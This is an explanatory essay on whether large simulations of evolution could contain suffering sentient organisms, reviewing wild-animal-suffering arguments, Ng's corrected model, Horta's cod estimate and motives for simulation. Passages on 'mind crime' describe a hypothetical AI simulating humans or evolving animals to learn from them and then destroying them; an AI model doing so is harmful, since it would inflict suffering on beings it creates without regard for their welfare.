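# Suffering in simulated evolution and artificial ecosystems

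## The concern and the ideas behind it

Simulated evolution means running natural selection, or something modelled on it, on a computer. Biologists use it to study how life develops, and engineers use it to find designs. It becomes a moral problem if the simulated organisms can feel. A large enough run might then repeat the hunger, disease, predation and early death of natural history, perhaps many times over. Most of the worry is about future simulations far more detailed than today's.

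Suppose a research group, some way into that future, wants to know how often intelligence arises. Earth is a single, biased sample, because nobody would be around to ask the question on a planet where intelligence had failed to appear. So the group sets up ten thousand virtual planets with different oceans, climates and gravity, puts simple animals on each, and runs them all for a billion years of simulated time, which is longer than animals have existed on Earth. At the end, it counts the planets where some creature learned to make tools. The group wants only this count, but getting it has also produced a billion years of creatures hatching, going hungry, catching parasites and eating one another on every planet, including those where intelligence never arose. Whether any of these creatures suffered depends on what they are and how finely the computer represents them.

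### How evolutionary search works

The basic procedure is simple. Evolutionary search finds designs by repeatedly varying a population, keeping or copying the better variants and discarding the rest.

A program might start with ten individuals, each a row of eight switches set on or off at random, with the goal of producing a row with every switch on. To choose which individuals to copy, the program scores them with a fitness function, which here counts the switches that are on. The ten rows might score 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 1, an average of 4. The program deletes the five worst, choosing at random which of the three 4s survives. It then copies each survivor once and flips one randomly chosen switch in each copy.

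A flip can raise or lower a row's score. Suppose the copies of the 6, of one 5 and of the 4 each gain a point, while the other two copies lose one. The new population scores 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 4, an average of 5.1. The program then scores every row again and repeats the process. Nobody has told it which switches to flip, and the improvement comes entirely from the deletions and the copying. After a hundred rounds it has made 510 rows and deleted 500 of them, which doesn't matter for rows of switches but might matter a great deal for animals.

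### Three kinds of system

"Simulated evolution" covers at least three things, and the worry tends to lump them together.

The switch example is an optimisation algorithm that borrows from evolution. A person writes the fitness function, and the individuals might be wing shapes, timetables or the settings of a neural network. They don't live in an environment, and deleting a bad wing shape doesn't kill anything. The case is less clear when an individual has to act to earn its score, as when a simulated robot must walk for a minute before the program can measure how far it got. Something then behaves for a while, and may receive signals that it is doing badly. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) warn in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that people could inadvertently create digital beings with mental lives, and give the example of the large number of agents that machine learning generates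 in the process.

In an artificial ecosystem, digital organisms compete for resources and affect one another's survival. These organisms are programs or simulated creatures subject to copying, variation and selection. Their fitness depends on whether they last long enough to reproduce, not on an explicit score. Starvation and predation therefore happen inside the simulated world, whereas deletion in the switch example was housekeeping between rounds. The organisms can still be tiny, with only a few dozen computer instructions each.

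The research group with its ten thousand planets is running a detailed simulation of biological evolution, with bodies and nervous systems, to learn about real animals. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, defines simulations as systems that people design and create to model other processes. By that definition, the planets are simulations of animal life but a wing optimiser is not, and an ecosystem of self-copying programs may not model anything beyond itself. The distinction matters for suffering because a model has to match its subject. If leaving out pain makes the simulated animals behave unlike real ones, the group has a scientific reason to put it back in, which the wing designer does not have.

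### Sentience, valence, moral status and s-risk

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A sentient animal can find cold unpleasant, whereas a thermostat only reacts to it. Some writers use the word for any kind of experience, but the narrower sense is the one relevant to suffering.

Valence is the good or bad quality of an experience, and it comes in degrees. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, list it among the dimensions along which conscious experience can vary, from weak pleasures and pains to strong ones. A mind might conceivably have experiences with no valence whatever. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes conscious subsystems of this sort, which a computer might create and erase in large numbers without any of them suffering. (The entry still counts that as something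 to avoid.)

Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, as a mouse does, and not only because someone else values it, as a laboratory might value an expensive simulation. Sentience is the most familiar ground for moral status, but Bostrom and Shulman leave room for others, so an organism that felt nothing would not automatically be excluded.

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth so far. This is close to the definition in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017). *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay by Althaus and Gloor for the Center on Long-Term Risk, refers instead to "cosmically significant" amounts. On the Earth-based definition, one faithful rerun of Earth's history would not qualify, because it would contain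 only about as much suffering as the original. A simulation of ten thousand planets might. Sotala and Gloor also point out that an outcome can be astronomically bad even if only a small fraction of a large enough population suffers severely. A simulation in which most animals are contented could therefore still be an s-risk.

### Where the concern came from

Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, became interested in simulations through his concern for wild animals. In *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, Tomasik (2015) argues that suffering plausibly outweighs happiness in nature, largely because so many animals have tens or hundreds of young that soon die. In the web version, he fears that future people will seed other planets with life, or run "sentient simulations", without much thought for the animals involved.

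The evolutionary version of the idea appears in Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, last revised in 2019). A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might run vast numbers of simulations of evolution on different kinds of planets to learn what kinds of extraterrestrials exist. Scientists might also simulate organisms that never existed, to explore the range of possible minds. Tomasik presents these as scenarios and doesn't try to prove that anyone will carry them out. He adds that simulations run by humanity's descendants would be more likely to contain sentience than those run by a random alien civilization, because people would tend to simulate things like themselves.

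Tomasik's later essay *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?* (2014) extends the concern to virtual wildlife of every kind, including an insect in a simulated living room. Much of this would involve no evolution. A virtual forest for visitors needs only copies of animals that people already know how to simulate, so it could contain suffering without the long series of failed variants that evolution produces.

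The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the concern "mind crime" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12* summarise mind crime as an AI containing morally relevant computations and treating them badly. Bostrom's example is an AI that simulates human beings to learn about their psychology and then destroys them, and it doesn't involve evolving animals. Bostrom and his co-authors later broadened the term to cover computations that are morally problematic in themselves, whatever their effects on the outside world. They also thought the issue might arise well before AI reaches human level, since many people already think some nonhuman animals are sentient and have some moral status.

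One participant in the reading group objected that mind crime doesn't fit Bostrom's category of "malignant" failures, which end in human extinction, because it leaves actual humans free to carry on as before. That seems right: a simulation that goes wrong in this way harms nobody outside it. The problem is awkward partly because nobody outside therefore has a selfish reason to switch the simulation off.

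Sotala and Gloor explicitly connected mind crime to evolution. They write that an AI could model the evolutionary history of life on Earth to obtain scientific information, or to judge whether it should expect to meet other civilizations, and that this could repeat the suffering of wild animals. Arbital describes a similar case, in which an AI models how intelligent life might arise on other worlds in such detail that the models become conscious. However, it focuses mainly on persons, and discusses a "nonperson predicate", a test that would certify some programs as definitely not people. A program that models a fish could correctly pass such a test and still contain pain, so safeguards designed around personhood would not cover most of what happens on the ten thousand planets.

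Lukas Gloor had already described the planetary experiment in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Under "ancestor simulations", he suggests that AIs could make evolutionary biology an experimental science by running evolution from different starting conditions, which could recreate millions of years of human or animal suffering many times in parallel. His other three scenarios are suffering AI workers, botched attempts to fill space with happy minds, and war between civilizations. The essay's larger conclusion is that altruists should focus on AI. Vinding, who shares the aim of reducing suffering, argues against that conclusion point by point in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

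DiGiovanni gives the fullest statement of the concern in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. He classes simulated evolution as an "incidental" s-risk, a side effect of something done for other reasons. He argues that if highly detailed world simulations are feasible, civilizations will plausibly run them because more detail improves forecasts, and that the same detail might make the inhabitants sentient. He adds that the operators might let the suffering continue because removing it could make the simulation less accurate, or could take time and effort they would rather spend elsewhere.

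These authors are not independent sources. Tomasik, Sotala and Gloor all had ties to the Foundational Research Institute, DiGiovanni cites Gloor for the evolution scenario, and Sotala and Gloor's passage on it is reprinted from Gloor's earlier work. Most of them give simulated evolution about a paragraph. The literature therefore contains a plausible mechanism that several people have restated, with very little testing of its parts.

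### The argument and its factors

Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Somebody with enough computing power will want to know how animals or minds evolve, and will run large simulations to find out.
2. Some of those simulations will represent animals in enough detail to make them sentient.
3. Sentient animals under natural selection suffer a great deal, and simulated ones would as well.
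4. Whoever runs the simulations will not take the suffering out.
5. Suffering in a simulated animal matters morally, just as it would in a biological one.

If all five hold, simulated evolution would add a great deal of suffering to the world, and enough runs would make it an s-risk.

Bostrom and Shulman defend something close to the fifth premise, proposing that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever material they run on. The second premise is weaker. Arbital concedes that an advanced AI might never need to simulate particular individuals, because an efficient model can work with probabilities over many possible individuals at once, but replies that even an abstract model might contain enough of the right computation to be conscious. That may be true, but it is only a possibility, and a researcher who just needs to know how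 many prey animals survive each winter can get by with a number for each species.

The second and fourth premises also both depend on the research question requiring a detailed simulation. That requirement is the reason to simulate animals finely enough for sentience, and it is also the best reason to leave the pain in. If the question can be answered with less detail, both premises weaken. Bostrom and Shulman, writing about harm to computer characters, suggest that it may often be practicable to design digital minds that achieve important goals without suffering. It is unclear whether this extends to research on evolution itself, since the suffering may be part of what the researchers are studying.

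The size of the problem is easier to think about as a product:

**expected suffering = N × p × s**

Here N is the number of organisms that ever live in the simulations, p is the chance that each is sentient, and s is the suffering in a typical organism's life if it is sentient.

N counts lives across all runs, including the many that end almost at once. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience, other things being equal. Someone who disagrees could discount exact repeats, but that would barely lower the count for the ten thousand planets, because they all start differently. Bostrom and Shulman also hold that running a computation in half the time leaves the quantity and quality of the experience unchanged, so a faster computer would not reduce the suffering.

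When organisms differ, the formula has to be applied to each kind separately. In an invented example, a thousand worms each have a 1% chance of being sentient and would suffer one unit if they were, while ten mammals each have a 90% chance and would suffer ten units. The expected suffering is 10 units for the worms and 90 for the mammals, or 100 in all. Multiplying the total population by the average chance and the average suffering gives only about 21, because the animals more likely to be sentient would also suffer more.

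If p, the probability that an organism is sentient, is one in ten for every organism, it does not follow that a tenth of them suffer. The doubt may be about whether computers can produce feeling at all. In that case, there is a one-in-ten chance that all the organisms in the run are sentient and a nine-in-ten chance that none are. The expected total of suffering is the same as if a tenth of them suffered, but the most likely result is no suffering at all. People who agree on the arithmetic may still disagree about how much to sacrifice to guard against the remaining chance.

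The formula also leaves out pleasure. Someone who thinks good experiences can make up for bad ones would want to calculate a second product for pleasure and weigh it against the first. They could accept every premise above without concluding that the simulation should never run.

Each factor calls for a different kind of evidence. Motives and computing power bear on N, and the level of detail bears on p. We start with s because biologists have long studied how evolved animals live and die.

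## Why evolved animal populations contain so much suffering

The case for a large s starts with the argument that first drew Tomasik to the subject, which is that most wild animals die young, after lives too short to contain much good. *Why wild animal suffering matters*, a page by the advocacy organisation Animal Ethics, also attributes suffering in the wild mainly to reproduction, since most of the young soon starve, dehydrate, freeze or are killed by predators. O'Brien (2024), a philosopher who writes about the long-term future of animals, points to antagonism, scarcity and reproductive strategies, all of which he treats as consequences of natural selection. He assumes, without arguing for it, that most wild animals have bad lives, which is common in this literature.

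The claim about early deaths is close to arithmetic. The claim about how those deaths feel is much harder to establish.

### Surplus offspring

Suppose a pair of frogs produces 10,000 eggs over a lifetime, and the pond's frog population stays roughly constant from one generation to the next. On average, two of those eggs become breeding adults and replace their parents. The other 9,998 die before breeding. If even 1% of the eggs became breeding adults, each pair would leave a hundred, and the population would grow fiftyfold every generation. After five generations there would be more than 300 million frogs for every one at the start.

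*Towards Welfare Biology* (Ng, 1995) reproduces a table from a biology textbook in which a bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs per brood, an American lobster 8,500 per spawning and a common scallop 2 million. Starlings lay only four to six eggs per clutch, but a pair that produces two clutches of five in its life still loses eight of the ten.

The same share of young die early whatever the cause of death. If someone cured every disease in a pond and each pair of frogs still laid 10,000 eggs, the population might settle at a higher level, but 9,998 of each pair's young would die early from hunger or predators instead. A bigger pond would hold more frogs with the same odds of survival, which only a lower birth rate can improve for long.

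How much suffering these deaths involve depends partly on how many of the animals were sentient before they died. Suppose, for illustration, that 7,000 of the 10,000 die as eggs or embryos, 2,900 as tadpoles and 98 as young frogs. If sentience begins at hatching, 2,998 of the animals that die were able to suffer, but if it begins only when a tadpole becomes a frog, 98 were. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, report that nobody knows exactly when sentience appears in development, and that the timing probably ranges from before hatching in some species to months after birth in others. They add that larvae with immature nerves and sense organs may feel less than adults do.

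### Ng's model and the error in it

Ng, an economist, tried to derive the balance of suffering and enjoyment from theory. For every animal that lives to mate, dozens or thousands starve or get caught first, and he found it difficult to imagine that such a life could be good on the whole. His toy example shows how much the balance depends on the birth rate. If an adult has ten young, of which three survive with a lifetime welfare of +2 each and seven die with −1 each, the total is −1. If the adult has only five young and two survive, the total is +1.

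Ng begins his formal model by asking why failure should hurt at all. An animal needs a reason to eat, but the difference between strong and mild pleasure would motivate it just as well as the difference between pleasure and pain. He bases his answer on the assumptions that feelings use up energy and tissue, that stronger feelings use disproportionately more, and that suffering takes about as much to produce as enjoyment.

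Suppose a feeling of strength x takes x² units of resources to produce. A gap of 10 between success and failure then takes 100 units if success feels like +10 and failure feels like nothing, but only 25 + 25 = 50 units if success feels like +5 and failure like −5. Selection for incentives that use fewer resources would therefore produce some suffering.

Now let n animals fail for each one that succeeds. The cost of suffering falls due n times and the cost of enjoyment only once, so the cheapest arrangement shifts towards enjoyment and each failure hurts less. Write E for the enjoyment of a success, S for the suffering of a failure, and C_E and C_S for what they cost. The best arrangement satisfies

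**n × E′(C_E) = S′(C_S)**

where the dash stands for the extra feeling that one more unit of cost would buy. A unit spent on suffering has to buy n times as much feeling, because n animals each have to spend it.

The reasoning holds up to this point. Ng then concluded from a diagram that total suffering, nS, must be greater than total enjoyment, E, and called this the "Buddhist Premise". Twenty-four years later, he and a co-author withdrew the conclusion in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (Groff and Ng, 2019), which showed that the last step doesn't follow. The equation determines the curve's slope at two points, but not how large the feelings are. Each failure causes less suffering than a success causes enjoyment, but whether total suffering is greater depends on how much less, which depends on how quickly costs rise.

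The effect is easy to see with four failures for each success and a gap of 10 between them:

| Cost of a feeling of strength x | Enjoyment of the one success | Suffering of each failure | Suffering of all four failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| x^(4/3) | 9.85 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| x² | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| x³ | 6.67 | 3.33 | 13.33 |

In every row, stronger feelings require disproportionately more resources, as Ng assumed. Yet enjoyment is sixteen times suffering in the top row, equal to it in the middle row, and half of it in the bottom row.

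Groff and Ng also worked out what condition the original proof needed. The equation gives n = S′/E′, so nS > E becomes S × S′ > E × E′. Each side is half the slope of the *square* of the feeling. Because C_S is smaller than C_E, the inequality must hold if the square of the feeling flattens out as spending rises. Ng had required only the weaker condition that the feeling itself flattens out. The bottom row of the table meets the stronger condition, but the top row does not.

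Nobody has measured the cost curve or established what the cost consists of. It might be neurotransmitters, energy, or the distraction that strong feelings cause. Groff and Ng use a logarithmic curve as an illustration, by analogy with perception, since people can tell a 10-centimetre line from an 11-centimetre one but not a 100-centimetre line from a 101-centimetre one. Whether enjoyment or suffering predominates then depends on each animal's budget for feelings. In their example's units, with two failures per success, enjoyment predominates below a budget of about 1.67 and suffering above it. With thousands of failures per success, the break-even point drops to about 1. If a bigger budget means more intense experience, suffering would tend to predominate in animals that feel more intensely, but Groff and Ng are unsure that the budget should be read that way.

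Another reason not to rely on either version of the model is that it is hard to see how selection could reduce the pain of an injury only for animals about to die. A tadpole has no way of knowing that it is doomed, and the two that survive grow up with the same kind of nerves as the rest. Yet with the frogs' 4,999 failures per success, the top row's cost curve would make each doomed tadpole's suffering less than a hundred-billionth of a survivor's enjoyment. Groff and Ng themselves say the model would be less informative if emotions mainly regulate mood or focus attention.

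So the correction removes an argument for net suffering but doesn't provide one for net enjoyment. Freitas-Groff, its first author, makes this point in a 2019 blog post, *How much do wild animals suffer*, and adds that writers often support the claim that suffering predominates with several sources that all cite the 1995 paper. Anyone who counted those sources as separate evidence should now be considerably less confident in that claim.

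### Horta's cod

The philosopher Oscar Horta relies on population dynamics, and his argument mostly survives the correction. Horta (2010), in *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes*, starts from a standard equation for population growth:

**dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)**

N is the size of the population, r its rate of reproduction and K the largest population the environment can support. Biologists named two reproductive strategies after r and K. "K-selected" animals, such as elephants, have few young and look after them, while "r-selected" animals have a great many and mostly don't care for them. Horta acknowledges that this is a simplification and that many species mix the two, but he argues that r-selection prevails among invertebrates, fishes and amphibians, and so among most animals. Since most of their young starve or are killed by predators soon after they become conscious, he concludes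 that there is far more suffering than happiness in nature.

The equation adds little to Horta's argument, which depends on the surplus of eggs, because growth stops when N reaches K whether each pair lays four eggs or four million. Horta concedes that many of the young die before they are developed enough to be sentient. He also considers the objections that small animals with simple nervous systems may feel nothing and that such brief lives cannot contain much suffering. He accepts that both lower the total, but thinks there are enough early deaths to outweigh them.

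His example is the Atlantic cod in the Gulf of Maine. Horta supposes a million fish laying 2 million eggs each, which makes 2 trillion eggs. He gives each egg a one-in-ten chance of becoming a young fish, gives each young fish a one-in-ten chance of being sentient, and assumes ten seconds of suffering before death. That comes to 200 billion expected seconds of suffering per spawning, or about 6,300 years. (He has every cod laying eggs, males included, but half of 6,300 years would make his point as well.)

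Horta's figure counts suffering but not pleasure. Browning and Veit include both for a single spawning of 2 million eggs. On Horta's assumptions, the young that die suffer for a total of 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days, while the two survivors live for 16 years each. Even if the dying suffer at the maximum of 100 on some scale and the survivors' lives are barely good, at 0.1 on the same scale, total pleasure still exceeds total suffering because the adults live so much longer. Browning and Veit put the ratio of pleasure to suffering at more than eight to one, although their figures give about five to one.

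But this calculation compares the whole lives of two adults with the eggs of one spawning. If a female spawned in ten seasons, she would lay 20 million eggs, and in a stable population two of them would still survive to breed. Suffering would then be about twice the pleasure. If the quality of an adult cod's life were 1 instead of 0.1, which is still barely good, pleasure would again be greater, by five to one. If the young also took ten minutes to die instead of ten seconds, suffering would again be greater. Nobody has measured any of these quantities in cod, so the calculation can show which of them matter but not whether there is more pleasure or suffering.

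### How animals die, and how they live before that

Browning and Veit argue more broadly that writers on wild animals exaggerate how bad death is and neglect what is pleasant in life. Predators usually kill quickly, since live prey may escape. Hyenas and African wild dogs are exceptions and may start eating before the animal is dead, but even slow kills tend to last minutes. Browning and Veit quote the philosopher Jeff McMahan's figure of "a quarter of an hour or more".

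Prey may also feel less pain than they appear to. Browning and Veit cite an experiment in which rats exposed to a cat became less sensitive to painful stimuli, and naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids, reversed the effect. The explorer Livingstone similarly recalled a dreamlike state while a lion held him. But McMahan notes that other people who have been attacked report terror and extreme pain. The rat experiment shows that fear can suppress pain, but not that most prey die without much of it.

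Browning and Veit say that deaths from hunger and illness can take days or even weeks. They expect long deaths to be less intense than short ones, and point out that a few weeks is a small part of most animals' lives. They acknowledge that the point about lifespan holds better for large animals than for small ones. Two weeks of starvation is about 0.4% of a ten-year life, while a larva that lives five days and starves for two spends 40% of its life starving.

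Parasites and infections also cause harm that isn't reflected in a count of deaths. A predator's attack is usually over in minutes, but many parasites need a living host and may stay in it for months. An animal can carry them through a long and, by evolutionary standards, successful life. Disease therefore affects the survivors as well as the surplus young, and calculations like the one for cod depend heavily on how good the survivors' lives are.

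It is similarly unclear how much wild animals suffer from fear. Prey animals feed in different places and breed less when predators are nearby, and laboratory rats and mice exposed to predators over long periods show strong signs of stress. Browning and Veit reply that the laboratory animals had little chance of escape, and that a wild animal might avoid a dangerous meadow out of caution without feeling afraid all day. Chronic stress also damages the body, so they expect selection to limit it.

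On the other side, they list eating, warmth, rest, play, mating, exploring and company. Birds may enjoy singing, since evidence suggests it involves the body's own opioids. They also suggest that being alive might itself feel mildly good, because an animal that enjoyed existence would try harder to stay alive. This idea could matter more than the rest because it would apply to every waking hour, but it is also the most speculative.

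Their complaint about neglect has support elsewhere. A 2019 review by Webb and colleagues, quoted in a report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, found that animal welfare science had concentrated on negative experiences at the expense of positive ones. Scientists may know of more kinds of suffering than pleasure in animals partly because they have studied suffering more.

Some critics think the comparison is the wrong test. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a paper about seeding other planets with life, argues that a small surplus of pleasure is not enough to justify creating a world of animals, who cannot consent and may have no way out. It also notes that people disagree about which pleasures could make up for which pains. Some would say no number of contented fish makes up for one animal burning alive. On that view, the result of the cod calculation doesn't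 matter if some of the suffering is extreme.

*The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, a reply to Tomasik, argues that wild animals certainly suffer but that nobody can show whether their lives are good or bad overall, partly because there is no reliable way to compare happiness across species. "Unprovable" may be too strong, since better measurements would narrow the range of plausible answers, but those measurements don't exist yet. In March 2026, Wild Animal Initiative's *Ensuring positive outcomes when managing wildlife for welfare* still described its task as developing baseline knowledge of what wild animals' lives are like.

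### The disagreement over insects

Any estimate of total suffering in nature depends heavily on the smallest animals. *Three preconditions for helping wild animals at scale* notes that the most abundant wild animals include fishes and invertebrates, which many people have assumed are not sentient.

Ng doubted that insects are conscious. He argued that consciousness uses resources and could only have evolved where it changes behaviour, so a species with only fixed responses would have no use for it. If insects have only reflexes, they have no welfare, good or bad. He left open which species are flexible enough to be conscious. Horta thinks many small invertebrates are probably sentient, but calls the doubt reasonable.

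Others accept that insects feel but dispute that their lives are mostly bad. One commenter on *Most animals have bad lives*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that pain is of little use to an insect that dies before it can learn from it, so selection should keep pain weak. The few insects that reach adulthood against enormous odds should get strong rewards. The commenter thought other people wrongly apply intuitions from species in which the death of a single offspring is a catastrophe.

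This is the same trade-off as in Ng's model, and it has the same difficulty. A death can hurt even if it is statistically normal. The point about learning is stronger, but it covers only pain that helps an animal learn, and pain might also make an insect pull away from something harmful immediately. Both p and s are therefore very uncertain for insects, and multiplying them by the enormous population N magnifies that uncertainty.

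### Which causes would carry over

*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* argues that there is no good reason to expect animals on a newly seeded planet to suffer less than those on Earth, because Earth is the only example we have and the new animals would descend from organisms that already live here. These reasons don't fully apply to simulations. Simulated organisms need not descend from anything on Earth, and the programmer decides what hunger, injury and death consist of. It therefore matters which causes of suffering come from evolution itself and which are particular to the animals that evolved on Earth.

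Surplus births and heritable differences are inherent in evolution. If variants pass on their differences, and the world has room for only some of their offspring, some lines will spread at the expense of others. Any finite world in which organisms can multiply will eventually run out of room, so it will also have O'Brien's scarcity, at least in the sense of more candidates than places. But the size of the surplus can vary enormously. The frogs produce 5,000 eggs for each place in the next generation, while a simulation might produce two candidates for each. An organism can also lose this competition without dying early, by leaving no offspring.

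Much of what makes losing out so unpleasant comes from Earth's biology. Starvation is slow because an animal's body lives off its reserves for days or weeks before it fails, whereas a digital organism that runs out of energy can vanish in a single step. Animals get infections because their bodies are warm, wet and full of nutrients that microbes can use. They eat other organisms because they cannot make their own food from sunlight, an ability a programmer could give to digital organisms.

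The division isn't exact. Something like parasitism might evolve in any world where one organism can live off another's resources, even if the programmer never put it there. But it wouldn't necessarily cause fever, nausea or weeks of wasting. Those would appear on the research group's ten thousand planets only if the group modelled bodies that could have them, or if its organisms evolved some equivalent.

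## Why a civilization would simulate the evolution of life and minds

How much of an animal's body and brain a simulation includes depends on its purpose. A simulation of how the first cells formed can leave out nervous systems, but one meant to find out what alien minds care about probably needs them. There are at least six reasons to simulate evolution, and they differ greatly in how much detail and how many runs they require.

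### Starting life and running it again

Researchers who study the origin of life want to know how ordinary chemistry turned into something that copies itself and passes on variations. A simulation of this would have to represent molecules, energy sources and perhaps mineral surfaces in fine detail. But it could stop once the copying started, which on Earth happened roughly three billion years before animals existed. A simulation can therefore be extremely detailed and still contain nothing that could plausibly suffer.

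The number of runs needed to see life begin depends on how unlikely that is, which nobody knows. Saad mentions estimates that life arises on a given Earth-like planet with odds of 1 in 10^40,000 or worse, while the observable universe may have only about 10^20 planets. If estimates like these are even roughly right, nobody will see life begin in a simulation by waiting for it. A group interested in later stages would add the first cells directly.

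A second line of research concerns whether evolution would produce similar animals if it started again from the same point. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould called this replaying the tape of life. The detail a simulation needs depends on the trait being studied. Testing whether eyes would evolve again requires light, bodies and some use for seeing. Testing the same for grief would require much more. Estimating how often a common trait evolves doesn't take many runs. If eyes appear in about half of all replays, a hundred runs will usually give an estimate within ten percentage points of the true figure, but every run in which eyes evolve will also contain animals.

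Saad describes a more ambitious replay, which would test an argument in moral philosophy. The argument is that evolution shaped our moral beliefs and a slightly different history would have given us different ones, so if there are objective moral truths, we could have found them only by luck. Saad suggests simulating evolution under a range of conditions that yield human-like creatures and checking whether their moral beliefs differ. If the creatures mostly agreed, the argument would lose its support. If they agreed about the importance of consequences but not about duties, the argument would cast doubt only on beliefs about duties.

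Few experiments seem more likely than this one to have sentient subjects, since every useful run has to end with creatures capable of moral beliefs. Saad himself lists it among research that could cause suffering on a catastrophic scale. He also concedes that the experiment would not address other versions of the argument, such as the objection that we would hold the same moral beliefs even if the moral truth were different.

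### How common intelligence is

The universe seems to have an enormous number of places where civilizations could arise, yet we see no sign of any but our own. One proposed explanation for this puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox, is a "Great Filter", a step between dead matter and a spacefaring civilization that almost nothing gets past. Saad suggests that simulations could help locate it. If the hard step is an early one, such as the evolution of complex animals, humanity has already passed it. If evolution produces intelligence easily, the hard step may still be ahead, and civilizations like ours may tend to destroy themselves. A civilization could therefore have both a practical and a scientific interest in the answer.

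For this purpose, intelligence has to appear in the simulation about as often as it would in reality. Nobody knows in advance which details affect that frequency, so a cautious group would probably include more detail than it needed.

It would also need a great many runs. If a fraction q of worlds produce intelligence, and the group wants to estimate q with a typical relative error of r, the number of runs it needs is about

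**n = (1 − q) / (q × r²)**

If one world in a thousand produces intelligence and the group will accept an error of 10%, it needs 99,900 runs. The accuracy depends almost entirely on the number of successes, and a 10% error requires about a hundred. With ten thousand planets, the group would expect only ten successes and could easily get six or fourteen by chance.

The table shows how the number of runs changes with the aim. Every row except the first is based on the assumption that one ordinary world in a thousand produces intelligence.

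| Aim | Approximate runs |
|---|---|
| Measure how often eyes evolve, if the answer is about half the time | 100 |
| Have a 95% chance of getting at least one intelligent species | 3,000 |
| Find out whether a large moon doubles the chance of intelligence | 47,000 |
| Measure how common intelligence is, with a 10% error | 100,000 |
| Collect a thousand intelligent species | 1,000,000 |

(The figure for the moon assumes the usual 5% standard of statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting the effect.)

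In every row about intelligence, more than 99.8% of the worlds never produce it. Some of these worlds never get past microbes, so they contain nobody who could suffer. But a world that produces fish or lizards and never intelligence may contain as many animals as Earth ever did. The group can't end such a run early, because intelligence might still evolve in the next hundred million years.

Starting each run later would save computing power without sparing many animals. Suppose microbes lead to animals in one world in a hundred, and animals lead to intelligence in one in ten of those. To measure the overall chance with a relative error of 10%, a group starting from microbes needs about 100,000 runs, of which about 1,000 contain animals. It could instead measure the two steps separately and start the second set of runs with ready-made animals. But measuring the second step with the same relative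 error still takes 900 runs, all with animals, so almost all the runs avoided are ones that contain only microbes.

### What other civilizations want

A civilization that expected to meet or bargain with others might want to know what they were likely to value and what they could do. Tomasik's scenario of a superintelligence studying extraterrestrials is an example. Only the successful runs provide data for this purpose, which is why the last row of the table is so large.

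This motive also requires the most detail. Values depend on brains, upbringing and institutions, so the simulation would have to continue past the first toolmakers and into their history, including any wars and famines. The group could run fewer full simulations by taking one promising species and replaying its later history a thousand times. But the resulting civilizations would all have the same ancestors, so the group would learn little about civilizations descended from other species.

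### Breeding agents and keeping nature

Someone might also simulate evolution to produce capable agents. Saad lists artificial selection over generations among the ways to improve intelligent systems. A developer needs only one success, which it can then copy, and on the table's assumptions about 3,000 runs would probably be enough. The developer doesn't have to follow natural history, so it can leave out parasites, intervene at any time and reward whatever traits it wants. But developers rarely stop at the first thing that works, so they might repeat the process for as long as better agents were worth having. Gradient training, which adjusts a network's settings directly, is also a strong alternative to evolution for this purpose.

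The sixth motive is to create more wild nature for its own sake, rather than to answer a question or make a product. Some people already value wild places they will never visit, and their descendants might want more of them to exist, even if they had to be simulated. The simulation would need whatever details they thought made an animal real, which might well include feelings. Since they wouldn't be trying to measure anything, they would have no natural number of runs at which to stop.

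I doubt that everyone who loves nature would want this.

Part of the appeal of wilderness is that nobody designed it, and a simulated world would lack that. Other civilizations might make worlds for entertainment. In *Natural evil*, a philosophical paper on suffering and simulation, Dainton imagines advanced beings with plenty of spare time creating vast numbers of worlds as art or amusement. Johnson (2012), in *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part I*, lists historical research, testing legislation and a better version of the game *The Sims* as possible reasons to run simulations. A world made for entertainment has to be convincing only where somebody is looking, so most of its animals may be scenery rather than simulated minds.

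### Ancestor simulations and the case for a ban

The best-known argument about what advanced civilizations would simulate concerns people. Bostrom (2003) argues in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilizations at our level die out before reaching technological maturity, almost no mature civilizations run many "ancestor simulations" of people like their forebears, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation.

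Only the second possibility is about motive. Bostrom points out that many humans would run ancestor simulations if they had the resources, so a civilization in which nobody did would have to be very different from ours. *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* also asks whether we would want to simulate human history and its countless variations, and notes that computer simulations share a function with experiments in the empirical sciences.

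One reply is that advanced civilizations might all come to forbid ancestor simulations because of the suffering inside them. Bostrom answers that it isn't clear that creating a human race is wrong, since most people think it very good that humanity exists. He adds that even if every civilization agreed that it was wrong, each would also need a way to stop its members from doing it.

The first answer works less well for evolution. People who are glad that humanity exists are mostly thinking of human lives, and they may not be glad of a world where fish lived for half a billion years and evolution went no further. The second answer applies equally to animals, and may even be stronger for them, because a ban on simulating fish would probably have fewer supporters. Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, also thinks that simulations are too useful for civilizations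 to give up and that a prohibition might not hold.

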